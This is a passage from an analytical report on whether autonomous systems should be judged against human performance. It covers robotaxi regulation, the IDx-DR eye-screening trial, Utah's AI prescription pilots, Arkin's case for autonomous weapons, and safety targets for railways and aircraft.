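| UN Regulation 185 (pending) | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a careful driver | National authority assesses the safety case and may order tests | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Necessary |
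| European Union (2022 text) | No unreasonable risk, with limits informed by human data | National authority audits and tests | Reporting; authorities can act on approvals | One input among several |
| China (from July 2027) | As safe as an attentive driver; no unreasonable risk | Company review, dossier audit and third-party tests | Periodic reviews; wider powers in the draft traffic law | Necessary |
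| United States, federal | No unreasonable safety defect | None; the manufacturer certifies | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | Not used |
| California | No unreasonable risk | DMV permits, plus the utilities commission for paid rides | Traffic notices, limits on operation, suspension | Not used |

"Necessary" here means that a system must at least equal a careful driver, which should make it safer than the average one. Britain also requires that the roads as a whole become safer. None of the regimes treats a better average as sufficient. In each, a developer with excellent crash statistics could still lose permission over a hazard it had failed to control. The German ethics commission's rule likewise made greater safety necessary but not sufficient.

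The regimes that don't require a comparison with human drivers could allow a fleet that is somewhat worse than those drivers in many small ways, though these regimes are not necessarily more lenient, as California's freeway ban showed.

### Staged permits

Expanding a fleet in stages limits how many people it puts at risk while there is little evidence of its safety. Suppose a regulator lets a developer expand after a million driverless miles with no more than one injury crash. This test would stop most fleets that drive no better than people. A fleet with the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's benchmark would pass about 11 per cent of the time, while one with Waymo's rate would pass about 85 per cent.

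A mileage requirement would not stop a fleet with a rare fault. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing during the trial. The requirement also rewards developers for driving on quiet roads in good weather. Regulators can improve the test by requiring specific conditions as well as miles, such as a winter, a major public event and a rehearsed traffic-light failure.

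The early stage, when a safety driver is aboard, has a different weakness because nobody finds out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken the wheel. The developer has to reconstruct the event in simulation, and an assessor should see the events the developer judged harmless as well as those it judged dangerous.

Staffing requirements can also be part of a stage. Shanghai's rules of October 2026, as the guide to Chinese standards describes them, start with one remote safety officer per car and allow up to three cars per officer with approval. Operators must also get someone to a stranded car within 15 minutes. At three cars per officer, a fleet of 800 would need 267 officers, close to the 270 people it would need in the earlier example of a power cut. The rule seems excessive on a normal day, when about seven people could answer every request, so a regulator might relax it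 for a developer whose cars can handle unpowered traffic lights without help. The rule offers little protection if the mobile network fails along with the power.

### Triggers for suspension

Shanghai also requires immediate suspension after certain serious crashes and events. An automatic rule prevents a company from keeping its cars running for weeks while it argues against a suspension. But a rule that halted the whole fleet after every serious crash would cost money and make the roads less safe. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, such a rule would stop it roughly every 23 weeks, often because of another driver's mistake. If each halt lasted two weeks and human drivers covered the 8 million miles Waymo would have driven, they would have about 30 injury crashes, compared with about five for Waymo.

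A regulator can reduce that loss by requiring the developer to provide crash data within a day or two and suspending operation only in the conditions involved in the crash, unless the data suggest a fault that could recur anywhere. If the developer withholds data, the regulator cannot tell which conditions are dangerous, and stopping the whole fleet becomes reasonable.

Crash triggers would not have applied to Waymo's illegal passes of school buses in Austin, because nobody was hurt. A different trigger could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops after a third illegal pass. At the 1.5 passes a week seen that autumn, the cars would have reached that limit in about two weeks. But such a trigger works only if someone notices the violations, and a district without Austin's bus cameras might have counted none. Developers should therefore have to search their own recordings for violations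 and report them, with a penalty for omissions large enough to outweigh the embarrassment of reporting.

### Approving software changes

A permit describes the system that the regulator examined, but the developer may replace the software a few weeks later. Requiring the regulator to approve every release would keep the permit current, but it would also delay repairs. If approval had taken four weeks, Waymo's cars in Austin could have passed about six more school buses before they received a working repair.

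China's new standard addresses the problem by regulating the company's procedures. Xiao and Ge report that the safety management system it requires must cover over-the-air updates, and that a separate mandatory standard governs software updates in general. British officials could attach conditions about updates to an authorisation. Reviewing procedures is faster than reviewing each release, and it catches companies that skip tests or lose track of versions. It can miss a bad update from a company that followed its procedures.

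Regulators could sort changes by what they do. A developer could make its cars avoid a road or slow down in rain without approval. It could release an urgent repair at once and submit the test results afterwards. A new vehicle, a new city or a wider range of weather would need approval first. Routine improvements are harder to classify. For example, Waymo would probably have called the August 2025 update that caused its school bus fault a minor change.

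Releasing the update to a small part of the fleet first might not have revealed the fault either. If 5 per cent of the Austin cars had received it, they would have made about 0.15 illegal passes on average in two weeks, which leaves an 86 per cent chance of seeing none. The developer would have learned more by replaying recorded encounters with stopped buses through the old and new software and looking for cases where only the new version drove on. A regulator can require that comparison for every release, keep some recordings that the developer has never seen, and check the results without having to approve each update in advance.

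## Applying the test to medicine, weapons, railways and aircraft

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers makes sense because the cars replace those drivers and crashes leave records. Other kinds of work differ in both respects. A doctor who renews the wrong prescription may never learn of the mistake, and on many metro lines an automatic system already stops the train if the driver misses a signal.

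### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find the disease early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

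*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial of IDx-DR, funded by the software's maker, IDx. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten practices and could fully analyse results from 819. Practice staff with four hours' training took the pictures for IDx-DR. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's answer.

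The specialists found disease that was more than mild in 198 people, and the software identified 173 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.2 per cent in the trial's statistical model. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, was 90.7 per cent. The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

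Both results beat their targets, but the statistical test only required the data to show that sensitivity was above 75 per cent and specificity above 77.5 per cent. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the 85 per cent target.

The trial also did not test human examiners on the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes in the usual way caught 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same grading standard. Those studies make it likely that the software beats a typical ophthalmologist, but they do not prove it because they involved different patients.

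Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so many see no ophthalmologist. Suppose 200 patients have the disease and half of them see an ophthalmologist, who catches 73 per cent of the cases seen. The ophthalmologist would find 73 cases, while screening all 200 patients with IDx-DR at their ordinary practice would find about 174. The randomised ACCESS trial supports the idea that convenience matters. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100 per cent.

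Errors in screening also do fairly little harm. If a fifth of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 26 people and refer about 74 unnecessarily. A specialist would examine those 74 before any treatment. The software did best on the most dangerous cases, catching 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

An ophthalmologist might notice other diseases, though. In the trial, the software did not flag six people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had glaucoma. The software was not designed to find it, so practices should tell patients that a clear result covers only one disease.

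An assessor should also check who was left out of the analysis. Black participants made up 28 per cent of the people whose results the researchers could analyse and 47 per cent of those whose results they could not. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race overall, but a gap that large in one group would rarely arise by chance. Some of these people lacked a grade from the reading centre, so the software may not be the cause. Even so, an accuracy figure does not cover patients who never got a result.

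### Why a trial can be fairer than road data

The eye trial could test two methods on the same patient, but a robotaxi and a human driver cannot go through the same junction at the same moment. Disease was also common enough that the trial's 819 people included 198 cases that could be missed, whereas human drivers have a serious crash about once in 4.7 million miles on Waymo's benchmark.

Blinding kept people's expectations from affecting the grades. The researchers also had an outside firm lock the software and hold the results until the end, so that IDx could not adjust its product during the trial. These precautions matter because laboratory results can overstate how well a system works in practice. An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the practices, where novices took the pictures and the reference standard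 was stricter.

A trial can also randomise patients, deciding by lot who gets the new system. With enough patients, this evens out differences between the groups, including those nobody has thought to measure. Road researchers have to adjust for streets, vehicles and underreporting one at a time, and cannot adjust for what they have not recorded.

A ride-hailing company with both robotaxis and human drivers could assign requests randomly, which would even out differences in routes, hours and weather between the two groups. If each group drove 4 million miles, the rates in Waymo's data suggest that the human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and the robotaxis about three. Such a trial would be well worth running, but it would be far too small to compare deaths. It also couldn't be blind, because passengers and other drivers would see whether a car had a human driver.

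Stored photographs make software updates easier to check too. Innolitics (2022), summarising an FDA file, describes a comparison of a later IDx-DR version with its predecessor on 850 participants from the original trial. The later version had a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent, against 87.4 for the earlier one, and a specificity of 90.1 per cent, against 89.5, but it could give a result for slightly fewer people. Developers can test driving software on old recordings, but if the new version brakes earlier, the other drivers in the recording can't respond. This problem doesn't arise with photographs, but a developer who keeps testing on the same 850 people may end up tuning the software to them.

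### AI prescriptions in Utah

The evidence is weaker for an AI system that renews prescriptions. In January 2026 Utah began a trial with Doctronic, a New York company. Medical Economics (2026) described the trial as letting AI approve some renewals without a physician's signature. The system covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented the trial, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

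Doctronic's researchers claim that its AI performs as well as practising clinicians and sometimes better. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's notes with clinicians' notes from 500 online urgent-care visits. The treatment plans were compatible in 99.2 per cent of cases, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. A physician reviewed the notes where a language model found that the diagnoses differed, and preferred the AI's in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine.

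These results do not establish that the AI is as good as a doctor at renewals. Most of the patients had new complaints, such as sinusitis and flu. A language model judged whether the plans were compatible. The clinicians had received the AI's notes before seeing the patients, so the notes may have influenced them and produced some of the agreement. The physician who reviewed the disagreements could tell from the style which notes the AI had written. Hayat and colleagues compared two sets of notes and had no independent answer like the one from the eye trial's reading centre, which depended on neither the software nor an ordinary clinician.

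The Utah trial provides more relevant data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the doubtful cases, at least one physician had approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would approve. If physicians checked only 10 per cent of cases, as Doctronic plans for the next phase, they would see about two of those 22.

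About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it never asked about. In August they were still approving every request, so nobody had yet tested what happens when the AI acts alone.

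Agreement with doctors also cannot show that a system is better than they are, because a system that agreed perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Utah could learn more by randomly assigning renewals to the AI or to ordinary practice, then counting missed doses, bad reactions and hospital admissions. The AI might do better in such a trial. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that trouble getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem. Utah's office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

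The trial should also count what patients lose when a doctor no longer handles their renewals. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can reveal a worsening illness. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A system could make every renewal decision correctly, and a patient's cancer could still go undiscovered for another year because the renewal didn't prompt a check-up.

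In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, complaining that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state let the trial continue but removed two drugs.

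In October a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to reach each new stage the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a patient who should not have the drug.

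Nolla's rule sensibly combines an average with a ban on one dangerous kind of error, but 100 patients are too few to test whether the AI obeys the ban. If five of them should not have the drug and the AI catches all five, the zero-event calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than 45 per cent of such patients. This is tolerable for acne creams because their risk is low. For a blood thinner, the state should require a much larger test, using invented patients if necessary.

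### Arkin's argument about weapons

The comparison is much harder for autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors and combine information faster. It also need not share the human tendency to ignore facts that contradict expectations, which Arkin says contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report abuses by the soldiers.

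Arkin takes his human benchmark from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, and 17 per cent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concluded that if robots did outperform soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. But his own prototype had run only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He later recommended limiting such weapons to narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, much as an operational design domain limits a robotaxi.

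*…And we are here as on a darkling plain* presents findings about soldiers' conduct alongside roboticists' claims that machines would behave better. The two are hard to compare because Arkin's survey, which shows that soldiers often behave badly, doesn't measure how often they shoot the wrong person. The mistreatment it counted was hitting or kicking civilians and needlessly damaging property, and a machine that selects targets would not replace the soldier who kicks someone at a checkpoint.

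An assessor would need to know how often humans and autonomous weapons kill wrongfully in similar missions, which would require armies to investigate each death honestly. A good record might not last, because the enemy would learn to deceive the machines. Total harm would also depend on how often armies used the weapons. If they halved the civilian deaths per attack but made war easy enough that commanders launched three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin acknowledges the worry that such weapons could make it easier to go to war.

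The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong person, because the programmer and the commander did not choose the victim and punishing a machine is pointless. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller defend the weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Arkin holds that a human must always bear responsibility for the use of these weapons.

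This objection would still hold if machines were proven to kill fewer civilians, because it would still be unclear who must answer for the remaining deaths. Governments could largely address it by making a named commander answerable for each deployment and giving victims' families a right to compensation. Critics could still reply that this assigns blame without showing that the commander deserves it.

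**Dignity.** Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still objects to it because of the moral basis of the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. On this kind of view, even a lawful target is owed a decision by another person. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues instead that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would, attacking only out of military necessity, never targeting civilians and minimizing incidental harm to them.

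Good enough performance would answer the dignity objection if dignity depends on how the weapon behaves, but no level of performance would if it depends on who decides. Someone who thinks it depends on who decides has to explain why a robot is worse than an artillery shell, which doesn't recognise anyone either. The best answer is probably that a gunner chose where to send the shell, but this is less convincing if a commander confines the robot to a small area containing only enemy tanks.

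### Railways and aircraft

Railway regulators usually ask more than whether a new system is safer than a human driver. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris had converted all of its line 1 to driverless trains by the end of 2012. On lines like these, signalling and automatic braking had already prevented many of the mistakes a driver could make, so the fair comparison was with the driver and the protection system together.

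Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided drivers would kill ten passengers per billion passenger-miles, and that automatic protection has cut this to one. A driverless train that killed five would be twice as safe as an unaided driver but five times as dangerous as the existing line, so GAMAB, the "at least as good" rule, would reject it. The railway operator also has to replace the driver's other jobs, such as watching the track and leading passengers out of a tunnel. Driverless lines commonly use platform doors to keep people off the rails, and controllers who can talk to passengers and send staff.

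Requiring new trains to be as safe as the old ones leads to few deaths, because passengers who can't take a new train can usually take an existing one, which is very safe. People who can't take a robotaxi may drive themselves instead. This is the main reason a demanding rule suits railways better than roads, though it also suits robotaxis when their passengers would otherwise take the metro.

The same rule could soon affect robotaxis, because Waymo is now an established driverless system. A newcomer with half the human injury rate would injure people nearly three times as often as Waymo does. Rejecting the newcomer would make the streets safer if its passengers rode with Waymo instead, but more dangerous if they drove themselves.

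Aviation regulators also started from the existing record. When they set targets for aircraft systems, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to be no worse, which allowed one serious accident caused by system failure in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. Each catastrophic failure should therefore happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and the regulators also require that no single fault can cause one.

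Aviation's total limit of one in 10 million hours equals the European Union's indicative limit for deaths caused by automated vehicles, but it is stricter in effect because one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people.

Flight testing can't practically prove the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours. The zero-event formula requires 3 billion hours without the failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year about 1,000 years. Engineers rely on backups instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 per cent of failures affect both computers, perhaps because they run the same software, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate.

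A strict numerical safety limit is also only as reliable as the assumptions used to check that a system meets it. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

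Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets argues in Streetsblog USA that regulators should treat driverless cars like aircraft. He says commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, and credits government regulation, which includes independent certification, compulsory incident reports and investigations that lead to changes across the industry. Regulators could adopt these practices for cars now without delaying a good system for long. But if they required driverless cars to match aviation's safety record before allowing them on the road, they would keep out a car that prevented 90 per cent of road deaths.

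### When the human comparison is persuasive

Five conditions affect how much an assessor can conclude from a system's advantage over people.

| Condition | Eye screening | AI prescribing in Utah | Autonomous weapons | Metros and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Independent grading of the same eyes | Mostly agreement with doctors | No reliable rate of wrongful killings | Good accident records, but few accidents |
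| Similar exposure | Same patients | Selected drugs and patients | Missions and enemies vary | Comparable lines and routes |
| Consent | Patient can decline | Patient knows it is AI and can decline | None from civilians or targets | Passengers choose to travel |
| Human fallback | Specialist examines everyone referred | Physician review, which shrinks over time | Often too slow | Controllers or pilots |
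| Someone who answers for errors | Maker, by contract | Unclear | Disputed | Operators and manufacturers |

Nobody can know whether a machine is better than a human operator unless outcomes are measurable and the two have similar exposure. Arkin's prediction about robots may be right, but an assessor has no way to check it. Robotaxis meet both conditions well for injuries but less well for deaths.

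The assessor should require a larger safety advantage when the people at risk have not consented. A patient who distrusts IDx-DR can see an ophthalmologist instead, so the regulator can leave some of the choice to her. Pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing a street with robotaxis, and civilians have even less choice about being exposed to an autonomous weapon.

A fallback allows a system to be less accurate, provided that the two fail at different times. IDx-DR misses about 13 per cent of diseased patients. If next year's screening were independent of this year's, both would miss fewer than 2 per cent of these patients. But the same software may overlook the same eye for the same reason, and the second screening would then add little until the disease got worse. The 737 MAX pilots were also a fallback, but Boeing overestimated how well they would cope.

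Making someone answerable for a machine's errors gives them a reason to fix its faults and gives victims someone to seek redress from, though it does not by itself make the machine more accurate. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, and calls this exceptional. Stanford Law School reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability, while Holland & Knight notes that Utah's newer agreements do not shield companies from liability. For driverless cars, Conner proposes a fund, paid for by the industry, that would compensate victims up to a set amount without making them prove fault. The companies would then settle among themselves who had caused the crash.
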